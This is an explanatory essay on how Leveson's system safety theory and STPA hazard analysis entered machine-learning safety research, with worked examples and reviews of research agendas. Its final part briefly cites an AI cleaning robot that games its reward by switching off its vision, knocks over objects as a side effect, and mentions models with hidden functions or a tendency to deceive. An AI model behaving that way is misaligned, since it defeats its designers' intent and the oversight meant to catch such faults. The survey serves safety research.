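# How system safety and sociotechnical ideas entered machine-learning safety research

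## What system safety claims, and who in AI research borrowed it

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding, eliminating and controlling hazards across a whole system and its life cycle. American aerospace engineers, including C. O. Miller, Jerome Lederer and Willie Hammer, created it in the 1950s, when existing safety methods were no longer adequate for military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed until it was too late. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to flaws in design, operations and management.

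The discipline's most prominent theorist today is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). She began as a computer scientist and took up the subject after an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about "software safety" on a torpedo project. She sets out her theory in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). A later textbook, *An introduction to system safety engineering* (2023), covers the field's fundamentals, history and legal framework. Her central claim is that accidents result from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, and that a system can do great harm even when every part works as specified.

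### Accidents as chains of failures

The older view treats an accident as a chain in which each event causes the next. For example, moisture corrodes a pressurised tank, the corrosion weakens the metal, the tank bursts, and fragments hit people nearby. To prevent this, engineers look for a link to break. They might coat the steel, make it thicker, fit a diaphragm that bursts before the tank does, put up a screen to catch fragments, or lower the pressure as the tank ages. Most links in such chains are component failures, so most remedies are stronger or spare components. Leveson grants that this works well for simple physical failures.

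One of her objections is that the analyst has to choose where the chain of events begins, and this choice determines what gets fixed. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The aircraft lost part of its passenger floor and the control cables that ran through it, and only the pilot's skill saved it. Although the door could look properly closed from outside when it was not, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed it and settled for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing it. Government investigators and engineers at a subcontractor had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. Almost two years later the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died.

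Software is also hard to fit into a chain of failures because it can cause an accident without failing. Programs do not wear out, and when one causes an accident, it has usually carried out instructions that were wrong for the circumstances.

### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander on 3 January 1999 and lost it during its descent to Mars. Nobody knows the cause for certain, but Leveson's 2004 study of five spacecraft accidents, *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, gives the most likely sequence of events.

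The lander had three legs that unfolded before landing, each with a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage on contact with the ground. On touchdown the software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds, because continued thrust could overturn the craft. The sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements did not mention it and the software designers did not allow for it. The software therefore registered the false signal as a touchdown. At an altitude of 40 metres, when it began using the sensor data, it shut down the engines. The lander fell and hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

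In her 2011 book, Leveson presents this as an accident without a failure, because the legs and the software both did what their requirements specified. But according to the 2004 paper, the requirements also obliged the software to protect against a premature touchdown signal or a failed sensor, so one can argue that the software did miss a requirement. The requirements did not mention the particular false signal that the engineers expected.

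In a plainer example, a computer at a British chemical plant controlled two valves, one for a catalyst and one for the water that fed a condenser. The water valve had to open first, but nobody told the software engineers, who apparently assumed the order did not matter. Every component worked as specified, but together they put the reactor into a dangerous state.

Leveson calls such events component interaction accidents, as opposed to component failure accidents. She also cites Lutz's study of 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system. The sample is narrow, but its findings are consistent with the accidents.

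The distinction affects the remedy. After the lander's loss, the official investigators recommended failure analysis and redundancy, the standard protections against hardware that breaks at random. Leveson objects that all software errors are design errors, so a second copy of the software repeats them. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had a primary and a backup guidance computer. Both received the same unexpected value and shut down as designed, and the rocket broke up and exploded.

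### Reliability and safety

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing which plant it belongs to and what else is connected to it. Leveson therefore calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it exists only at the level of the whole system. In her simplest illustration, a gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is much less safe in the mall.

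A system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. A chemical plant may meet its production targets year after year while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is unreliable, but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does, it bursts at a higher pressure and causes more damage.

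Leveson concludes from this that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Component failures are still one cause of accidents in her theory, and an engineer still has to ask why the system had no adequate defence against them.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson replaces the chain of events with STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It draws on systems theory, which dates from the 1930s and 1940s and deals with systems whose parts interact too strongly to be studied separately. In STAMP, accidents happen when the limits that keep a system's behaviour safe are not adequately enforced.

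An analysis starts from a *loss*, an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, pollution, property damage or a failed mission. The designers of a spacecraft for an icy moon also counted it as a loss if a later mission mistook organisms from Earth for native life.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Leveson writes the relation as a simple sum:

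Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

Leveson deliberately defines "hazard" more narrowly than other fields do, so that it covers only states which the system should never enter and which a designer can do something about. In aviation, a mountain in the flight path is often called a hazard, but she applies the term to an aircraft flying too close to the mountain. Similarly, she counts two aircraft in the air as a hazard only when they are closer together than the minimum separation, since air traffic control exists to make flight possible.

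What counts as a hazard depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The designer of a chemical plant does not control the wind or the growth of nearby housing, and so treats the uncontrolled release of chemicals as the hazard. If the system includes the local government, the design also covers land use and emergency evacuation.

A *safety constraint* is a limit on behaviour that prevents a hazard. For example, the doors on an automated train must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform. Constraints can conflict. The same doors must open anywhere in an emergency, and designers have to resolve this before the train runs.

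The *safety control structure* is the hierarchy of people, organisations and software that imposes these constraints. In a regulated industry it runs from the legislature through regulators and company management down to operators, automated controllers and the physical process. Laws, standards, budgets and commands pass down the hierarchy. *Feedback*, such as incident reports, audits, test results and sensor readings, passes up it, and each level uses it to check whether the level below is keeping within its constraints. In Leveson's diagram of the structure for drinking water in Ontario, the province sets up and oversees the regulators, while local utilities add chlorine and measure how much remains. Delay matters at every level. A chlorine reading is quick, a laboratory analysis of the water is slower but more accurate, and a new standard can take years and lag behind the technology it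 governs.

A system of this kind, in which technology, people and institutions together produce the outcome, is called a *sociotechnical system*. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) notes that sociologists often use "sociotechnical" for work that takes social and organisational factors into account, whereas her own approach also requires systems theory and its concepts of constraints and control.

Each controller in the hierarchy, whether a person, a program or an agency, works from a *process model*, a representation of what it controls, including the current state and how that state can change. A thermostat's model may include little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller needs a far larger model. Having a process model is one of four conditions for control that Leveson takes from control theory, and the lander illustrates each of them.

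| Condition | What the controller needs | The lander's descent software |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A constraint to enforce | Keep the force of impact below a maximum |
| Action | A means of changing the state of the process | Commands to the descent engines |
| Observation | A means of finding out the state of the process | Signals from the leg sensors |
| Model | A picture of the process and how it changes | "Landed", at a height of 40 metres |

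Misleading feedback produced a wrong model, which led to a command that would have been correct on the ground. People make this kind of error for much the same reason. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, an indicator led operators to believe that a valve had moved, but it showed only whether the valve had power.

STAMP fits every accident because its list of causes is exhaustive. Either a controller did not enforce a constraint, or it gave appropriate commands and something below it did not follow them. No accident could refute STAMP, so its value depends on whether analysts who use it find dangers that other analysts miss. The two main methods built on it are STPA, for analysing hazards in advance, and CAST, for investigating accidents. Leveson, who invented STAMP, judges from her own and her colleagues' experience that methods built on it are more effective and cheaper than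 the older ones.

### Drift towards higher risk

Control that is adequate at first may become inadequate over time. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher whose work Leveson builds on, argued that organisations under competitive and budgetary pressure migrate systematically towards the boundary of safe behaviour. Many people in different departments each save a little time or money in their own work. None of them can see how close the whole organisation has come to that boundary, and eventually an ordinary act sets off an accident.

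Rasmussen's example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member responsible for closing them was asleep. To keep to the schedule, the first officer had gone to the wheelhouse without waiting to see the doors closed, as officers commonly did. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. The open car deck, which let vehicles drive on and off quickly, also let the water run to one side. The people who planned the ship, the harbour and the timetable had each made reasonable decisions given the information they had.

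On this account, failures that look coincidental can share underlying causes. When toxic gas escaped from the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, in 1984, the refrigeration unit, flare tower, vent scrubber, alarms and water curtain were all out of action. Leveson attributes this to long-standing systemic causes rather than an extraordinarily unlucky set of independent failures. The official investigators of the Mars Polar Lander loss likewise found that pressure to meet cost and schedule goals had led to too many cut corners.

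Rasmussen concluded that the drift is predictable because people who adapt to cost pressure are optimising. Leveson infers that designers can prevent it or managers can detect it from early indicators. The accidents are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because investigators reconstruct drift after a disaster, and organisations that faced the same pressure without a disaster rarely receive the same scrutiny.

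### Normal accidents and resilience engineering

Two other schools of thought cover much of the same ground. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling, because trouble in one part spreads before anyone can understand or stop it. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) agree that both properties raise risk but reply that engineers choose them. Air traffic control, for example, is as safe as it is because its designers divided the airspace into sectors with few, controlled handovers. The historical evidence is inconclusive. They count the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation as evidence against Perrow, but acknowledge that, given the many near misses with nuclear weapons, it could equally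 be due to luck.

Resilience engineering starts from how people keep messy systems working by adapting to them. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) treats it as the same school as "Safety-II". According to the blog post *Safe by design?* (2020), adherents of resilience engineering regard dependence on human adaptation as inevitable, while Leveson regards it as dangerous and a sign that the designers have not finished their job. Leveson also rejects Erik Hollnagel's aim for Safety-II, that as many things as possible should go right, because a chemical plant can produce more and pollute more in the same year. She does want systems that leave people room to handle the unexpected, but she objects to designs that are safe only if people succeed in handling it.

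Three groups of AI researchers have taken up these ideas. Researchers on catastrophic risk, who worry that AI could cause mass deaths or permanently limit humanity's potential, brought them into agendas for machine-learning safety. Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, and others apply system safety to AI in public use, such as the systems governments use to make decisions about citizens. Researchers on sociotechnical evaluation want to test AI systems together with the people who use them and the institutions around them.

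## How a systems-theoretic hazard analysis of an AI system is done

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to carry it out on a real project. The analyst starts from the outcomes people want to avoid and works backwards, in four steps, to the ways they could happen.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
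|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | What stakeholders value, and a decision about where the system ends | A short list of losses, and hazards that could lead to them |
| Control structure | Knowledge of who and what makes decisions | A diagram of controllers, their commands and their feedback |
| Unsafe control actions | The commands in the diagram and the list of hazards | A list of commands that would be dangerous in a given context |
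| Loss scenarios | Each unsafe control action and the diagram | Explanations of how it could happen, and safety requirements to prevent it |

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses the Mars Polar Lander to show how the parts of the analysis relate. The loss is the crash, the unsafe control action is the computer's command to disable the thrusters while the lander was still in the air, and the loss scenario is the false touchdown signal that led to that command.

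The same steps apply to an AI product. In an invented example, a hospital's AI assistant drafts medication instructions, giving the drug, dose and times. A pharmacist reads each draft and approves it or sends it back. Nurses on the ward follow the approved instructions.

### Losses and hazards

The analyst begins by asking who the stakeholders are and what they cannot accept. At the invented hospital they might settle on four losses:

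- L1: a patient dies or suffers an injury
- L2: a patient goes without necessary treatment
- L3: a patient's medical information reaches someone who has no right to it
- L4: patients or staff lose trust in the pharmacy

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, who wrote a guideline to STPA for AI developers, recommend four to six losses and no more than ten. They suggest starting with two to six hazards, each of which names the system, an unsafe condition and the losses it could cause. The hospital's list might be:

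- H1: the ward has an approved instruction that is wrong for the patient (L1, L2, L4)
- H2: the ward has no approved instruction when a dose is due (L1, L2)
- H3: an instruction contains another patient's information (L3, L4)

"The model makes a mistake" would be a poor entry, because the pharmacist can still correct it before it endangers anyone. H1 also covers cases in which the model made no mistake. For example, a draft that was correct in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon if the patient's kidneys have begun to fail.

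The analyst also has to decide what to count as part of the system. The hospital controls which drugs the assistant handles, who checks the drafts and how much time they have, but not how the supplier trained the underlying model. An analysis for the hospital therefore treats the training as part of the environment, while an analysis for the supplier would include it in the system.

### The control structure

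Next, the analyst draws a diagram of the controllers, with the most powerful at the top. Arrows pointing down stand for control actions, and arrows pointing up stand for feedback. The hospital's diagram has six control actions:

| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy management | Sets the list of drugs the assistant may handle | Assistant | Number of drafts for each drug |
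| Pharmacy management | Sets the number of drafts to check each day | Pharmacist | Number of approvals |
| Software team | Installs a new version of the model | Assistant | Results of accuracy tests |
| Assistant | Writes a draft | Instruction | Patient's record |
| Pharmacist | Sends a draft back | Assistant | Revised draft |
| Pharmacist | Approves a draft | Instruction | Draft and patient's record |

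The diagram already shows a weakness, because no arrow runs from the ward back to the pharmacy. If a nurse notices a wrong dose, the pharmacist and the managers may not hear of it.

For each controller, the analyst also notes how it makes decisions and what its process model contains. The pharmacist's process model includes beliefs about the patient's condition and about how often the assistant is wrong.

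### Unsafe control actions

The analyst then takes each control action in turn and asks how it could lead to a hazard. STPA distinguishes four ways. For the pharmacist's approval, they give these answers:

- *Not giving it:* the pharmacist does not approve a correct draft, and the patient misses a dose (H2).
- *Giving it:* the pharmacist approves a draft with the wrong dose (H1).
- *Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order:* the pharmacist approves a draft before the arrival of a blood test that would have changed the dose (H1).
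- *Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long:* approval is a single act, so this does not apply.

With six control actions and four ways each can be unsafe, the analyst has 24 questions to answer. The last of the four ways matters only for actions that continue over time, such as the daily number of drafts. Managers might raise that number during a staff shortage and leave it there when the shortage ends. Answering all 24 questions makes the analyst less likely to overlook actions that look harmless. A software update may improve the model's average accuracy and still be unsafe if it introduces a kind of error that pharmacists have not learned to look for.

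A complete entry in the list has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. For example, "the pharmacist (controller) gives (type) approval (action) when the draft contains a wrong dose (context), leading to H1." The context matters because approving drafts is the pharmacist's job and is dangerous only under certain conditions.

### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst asks why a controller would take an unsafe control action. The cause may be how the controller makes decisions, a wrong process model, or missing or misleading feedback. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon expect at least two to five scenarios for each unsafe control action.

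Suppose the assistant makes an error in 1% of its drafts. At 200 drafts a day it makes two errors. The pharmacist catches 90% of them, so 0.2 a day reach patients, or one every five days. The managers see that the pharmacist approves nearly every draft, conclude that the pharmacist can check more, and raise the number to 1,000 a day. The assistant now makes ten errors a day. The pharmacist has less time for each draft and has come to expect drafts to be right, and so catches only 60% of the errors. Four a day now reach patients.

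The model has not changed, and it would score 99% on an accuracy test both times. Errors reach patients twenty times as often because there are five times as many drafts and each error is four times as likely to get past the pharmacist. To return to the original rate at 1,000 drafts a day, the pharmacist would have to catch 98% of errors. If the pharmacist still caught 60%, the model would have to make one error in 2,000 drafts instead of one in 100.

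The analyst turns scenarios like this into safety requirements. The hospital might limit the number of drafts per pharmacist, require wards to report wrong instructions to the pharmacy, and occasionally insert an error to see whether the pharmacist notices. STPA gives the hospital a reason to measure how many errors the pharmacist catches, which a test of the model alone would leave out. Somebody would still have to measure the percentages, because STPA does not supply them.

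### Trials on AI systems

Most of the early work on STPA and machine learning concerned vehicles and robots. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers published between 2015 and 2023, selected from 144 found in a literature search. Self-driving cars were the most common subject, followed by robots and then autonomous ships, though two papers examined privacy in smart televisions and electronic health services. Seventeen of the 31 modified STPA or combined it with another method. The usual result was a list of safety requirements, and four papers also derived test cases.

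Only two of the 31 papers modelled both how the system operated and how developers had built it. Qi and colleagues regard this as a major gap. They argue that for older kinds of system, a record of failures in operation is normally enough to find the root cause. When a machine-learning system fails, the cause may lie in the data or the training, where an analysis of its operation would not find it.

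Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to more than physical accidents. Their 2022 paper, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks*, used it to look for social and ethical risks and for design changes that would reduce them. Their 2023 paper, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, proposed using system safety to both develop and assess machine-learning systems. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon cite the 2023 paper as one of only a few applications of STPA to AI systems and the harms of algorithms.

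The most informative trial compared STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). An analyst using FMEA divides a product or process into parts and lists the ways each part can fail. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get its risk priority number. According to 2018 slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, STPA catches dangerous behaviour that occurs without any failure, while FMEA catches failures that are not dangerous.

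Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both methods to text-to-image models. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 professional artists. From these they identified six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They then examined three stages of a product's life, and the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage.

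| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and images | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker's use of the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The two lists overlapped considerably. With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words or words that only certain social groups use, so the finished model might serve artists from those groups badly. As far as the authors knew, nobody had pointed this out before.

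The analysts found problems between teams only when they used STPA. In one unsafe control action, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. This could lead to all three hazards at that stage: poor-quality data, harmful content and a lack of diversity. At the next stage, the analysts found that the product team never saw the results of the image filter, which the other team had designed. The FMEA of the training data listed the steps in filtering the data, so a late message between two teams had no obvious place in the analysis.

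The trial cannot show which method finds more real dangers. The same person led all six analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the next. None of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they could check their results only against published work, because most of the events they were predicting had not happened.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon reused the text-to-image analysis and added two medical systems. A hospital in the Netherlands was developing a linear regression model to warn of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies before a doctor suspects it. The model ran in the background for research, and clinicians did not act on its warnings. Researchers in Canada were developing an algorithm to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas without a person approving each dose. It used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial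 and error from a numerical reward.

The analysts listed 33 unsafe control actions for the sepsis system: nine in preparing the data, 12 in building the model and 12 in using it. One hazard was that the training data might contain measurements taken only because a physician already suspected sepsis. A model that relied on them could look accurate without giving any earlier warning. In clinical use, too many alarms could lead physicians to ignore them. According to the paper, an audit of the model alone might show acceptable accuracy but miss the danger of a physician trusting or misreading an imperfect alert.

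For the insulin system, the analysts found 17 unsafe control actions in the device's operation, all of which led to too much or too little insulin. The patient could not send feedback directly to the pump or the algorithm. The algorithm depended on a glucose sensor, so an inaccurate reading could lead it to set the wrong dose. A separate analysis of the algorithm's design raised the possibility that a badly chosen reward would favour quick falls in glucose over the patient's long-term health.

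### What the researchers changed

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon call their adapted method PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It keeps the four steps but changes how analysts carry them out.

In PHASE, losses include poor performance and social harms as well as death, injury and damage. Leveson's definition allows this, since she counts a failed mission as a loss. But in the text-to-image case, including poor performance makes "system cannot generate an image" a hazard. A product that fails to work then counts as unsafe, which blurs Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. PHASE also places the system's boundary around the work of developing or using a model, where people can make decisions, instead of around the model itself.

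Analysts drawing the control structure allow for components whose role depends on how people use them. The sepsis team drew two diagrams of the alarm, though its software may be the same in both cases. In one, physicians are free to ignore the alarm, so they sit above it and receive its warnings as feedback. In the other, the hospital requires physicians to use the alarm, so it sits above them and has a control action of its own.

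The search for unsafe control actions needed little change, although whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social context than on technical timing. PHASE adds a category of loss scenarios for models whose capabilities change. Developers may retrain a model, or users may find new purposes for it, while the safeguards stay the same. Leveson's theory already covers organisations that drift towards danger, but in these scenarios the component they are trying to control also changes.

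The authors tried out the guideline with students in a graduate course and revised it in response. Because the sepsis and insulin systems were still research projects, the analyses could not show whether patients would be safer as a result.

### Where the method strains

An STPA diagram is supposed to describe how each controller makes decisions, but nobody can fully do this for a large neural network. Developers told Rismani, Dobbe and Moon that they had little insight into, or control over, what their models had learned. The three researchers respond by concentrating on what people can control, such as the training data, the filters and the decision to publish an image. Rismani and colleagues had already shown that this approach could identify dozens of possible problems without any details of the model.

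Qi and colleagues' version of the method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for each stage of development and also divides the model into its layers, so that analysts can trace a fault to a place inside the network. They tried it on an automatic emergency braking system and compared the result with an earlier STPA of such a system. They mainly compared the control structures, since a diagram with more control actions may lead the analyst to more unsafe ones, but this is weak evidence of better safety. It also remains hard to say what a layer has learned, even when its general function in the network is clear.

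Open-ended products pose a different difficulty because the analyst cannot list everything people will do with them. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for a text-to-image product, and narrowed it to making and sharing a particular storyboard. Within that boundary, someone can prevent a harmful result by changing the prompt, adjusting the filter or not publishing. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, from the software security company Trail of Bits, proposes a more general approach, in which developers assess hazards against an operational design domain. This idea, borrowed from self-driving cars, is a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly.

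Both answers are more precise because they leave some uses out. An analysis of storyboards is of little help in assessing forged news photographs, which the same product may be able to make. This problem is even greater for frontier models, though some researchers have applied STPA to them.

People disagree much more about what counts as a harm from AI than about whether a plane crash is a loss. Rismani and colleagues note that an artist may choose an image that harms some viewers, which may or may not count as a failure because some art is meant to provoke. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon reply that when analysts have to list the losses first, others can see what is missing and challenge the list, although the method cannot ensure that the list is thorough.

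This helps with forgotten losses, but less with conflicting ones. A stricter image filter lets through fewer harmful pictures but blocks more legitimate ones, and STPA has no rule for choosing between these losses. The PHASE guideline's worked example concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. The example lists both "loss of justice" and the developer's loss of reputation, but doesn't indicate how much each should count.

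The results also depend on who does the analysis. The two text-to-image papers accidentally illustrate this, even though they share a lead author. The 2023 paper links harmful content in the training data to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation. For the same case, the later paper's supplement slightly rewords the hazard and replaces loss of quality with loss of diversity.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, examine the same system and compare their lists, and they call for industry standards for a good analysis. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. This structure should help with whatever is in the diagram, but not with people the analyst left out. The diagrams of the sepsis alarm in use, for example,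 omit nurses and parents for simplicity.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that drawing everything as control and feedback captures shared decisions and social influence poorly. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA is too slow for rapid development and that developers often lack the necessary training, and it proposes using large language models to support the work. PHASE offers templates and a worked example instead, but it is still meant for users who know the system and are comfortable reasoning about control.

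Finally, STPA produces a long list with no order of importance. FMEA's risk priority number provides a crude order. A failure that scores 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other two scales gets 40, which ranks it below a moderate problem that scores 4 on all three and gets 64. An analyst using STPA could rank hazards by the number of losses they threaten, but in the insulin case both of the device's hazards threatened all four. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon leave priorities to a later stage, when the team writes its safety requirements. A 2023 report on STPA by the Finnish research centre VTT also treats prioritising as an extension to the four steps.

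A team therefore needs information from outside the method to rank scenarios. At the invented hospital, the error rates would be enough to compare two remedies. At 1,000 drafts a day, halving the model's error rate would reduce the errors that reach patients from four a day to two. Giving pharmacists enough time to once again catch 90% of errors would instead reduce them to one a day.

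## Safety engineering in research agendas on catastrophic AI risk

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers concerned about severe harm from AI wrote several agendas for technical safety work. Leveson's ideas entered them gradually. A 2016 agenda does not cite her, its 2021 successor cites her once, and a 2022 paper cites three of her works and takes part of its framework from them.

### Accidents as design errors

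In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described an accident as a case in which a system designed for a certain task produced harmful and unexpected results. They thought that public discussion had focused too much on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, and they wanted problems that researchers could study immediately. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. They sorted five problems by where the design went wrong.

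| What went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is right but too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object |
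| The robot learns badly | Unsafe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The robot learns badly | Distributional shift | Use an office cleaning method on a factory floor, where it is dangerous |

The robot that switches off its vision resembles the Mars Polar Lander in Leveson's account of that accident. Each does what its specification asks, but the specification leaves something out. Amodei and colleagues reached this point independently of Leveson and do not cite her. The safety engineering they mention is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification. Other researchers had verified an aircraft collision avoidance system this way, but Amodei and colleagues noted that the technique is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

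*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* analyses the designer and the machine, but not an office manager who decides how long the robot works unattended. Roel Dobbe later criticised this framing, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the problems with real cases to find what the framing misses.

Earlier in 2016, Kush Varshney of IBM had drawn more directly on engineering. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, he defined safety in terms of risk, uncertainty and the severity of harm, and applied four strategies from other branches of engineering: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards.

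### Systemic safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised and expanded the 2016 list. It divided the field into robustness (withstanding attacks and rare events), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (steering a model's objectives) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in a model's surroundings).

To explain why the work should start early, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimates that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. C. O. Miller, a founder of system safety, co-wrote the report. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Leveson here, and nowhere else. The 75% figure supports their case less than it seems to, because it concerns the early stages of a single project. An early decision about an aircraft's design binds everyone who works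 on that aircraft, but early research on a technology doesn't bind anyone in the same way. Their other example, the Internet, fits better, because its original design left out security and engineers have been patching it for decades.

They also warned against relying on older safety methods. They expected software methods to generalise poorly to machine learning, where behaviour comes from numerical weights that nobody wrote, just as methods for electromechanical hardware, such as FMEA, had failed to generalise to software. Leveson makes the same complaint about hardware methods. The argument about software methods applies best to those that inspect code. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats this argument, saying that software safety engineering needs a "control structure" that people program explicitly. This could confuse readers of Leveson, because the phrase here means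 the logic inside a program. Leveson's control structure also includes managers and regulators, and an analyst can still draw those when the software is opaque.

Of the four areas, systemic safety sounds closest to system safety, and Leveson shares its premise that a reliable technology can be unsafe because of the conditions around it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons are reliable but became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turbulence. The research they proposed, however, applies machine learning to the surrounding conditions. Some models would detect intruders in computer networks and patch insecure code, while others would forecast political events and suggest considerations to leaders in a crisis.

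A system safety engineer would ask who can give which orders in such a crisis and what information those people receive. A forecasting model adds another source of feedback to that structure, one that may be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues addressed part of this danger when they warned that leaders might rely on the tool too much or take more risks because of it. They also accepted that technical fixes have limits, and explained that they were writing for technical researchers.

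### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, set out to give this field a proper vocabulary. "X-risk" is short for existential risk. They complained that much safety research aims to reduce such risk but relies on "inchoate hazard analysis", and they offered concepts from risk analysis and system safety instead. The first is an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

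"Hazard" here means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from houses (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika assign each area of AI safety research to a part of the equation.

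| Research area | What it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Vulnerability | A model that withstands malicious inputs |
| Monitoring | Exposure | A detector that finds a model's hidden functions |
| Alignment | Hazard | A model with less tendency to deceive |
| Systemic safety | All three | Better computer security around the model |

They define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm", citing an emergency management guide and Leveson's book. Leveson's own definition covers only states of a system, so she counts an uncontrolled release of chemicals as a hazard, but not the chemicals themselves. Under the broader definition, a powerful model can count as a hazard just by existing, and the definition doesn't identify which state to prevent. Its advantage for this subject is that it doesn't require a list of dangerous states, which nobody can yet write for a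 system that does not exist.

A second version of the equation divides the result by the ability to cope. If people lose control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is then infinite. Taken literally, this makes the equation useless for comparing remedies, because halving the exposure would still leave an infinite risk. They call the equation "notional" and say that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction, which avoids the problem. The equation therefore serves as a checklist of where to intervene and can't produce an estimate of the risk.

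### Nines of reliability

For measurement they turn to "nines of reliability". If an event succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A success rate of 90% gives one nine and 99.99% gives four. Raising the rate from 90% to 95% halves the failure rate and adds 0.3 of a nine. In the table, *p* is the chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, assumed to be the same every year.

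| Chance of a safe year | Nines | Average wait for a catastrophe | Chance of a safe century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 years | 0.003% |
| 99% | 2 | 100 years | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 years | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 years | 99% |

For most technologies, people accept the remaining risk once reliability reaches a certain level. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such level exists for existential risk, because a single failure is permanent. Each extra nine of annual reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so by this measure the benefit of further work does not fall off steeply. But the chance of a safe century rises by more than 50 percentage points with the third nine and by fewer than ten with the fourth. The argument is strongest for people who give great weight to the distant future, and it assumes a constant rate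 of risk, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a simplification.

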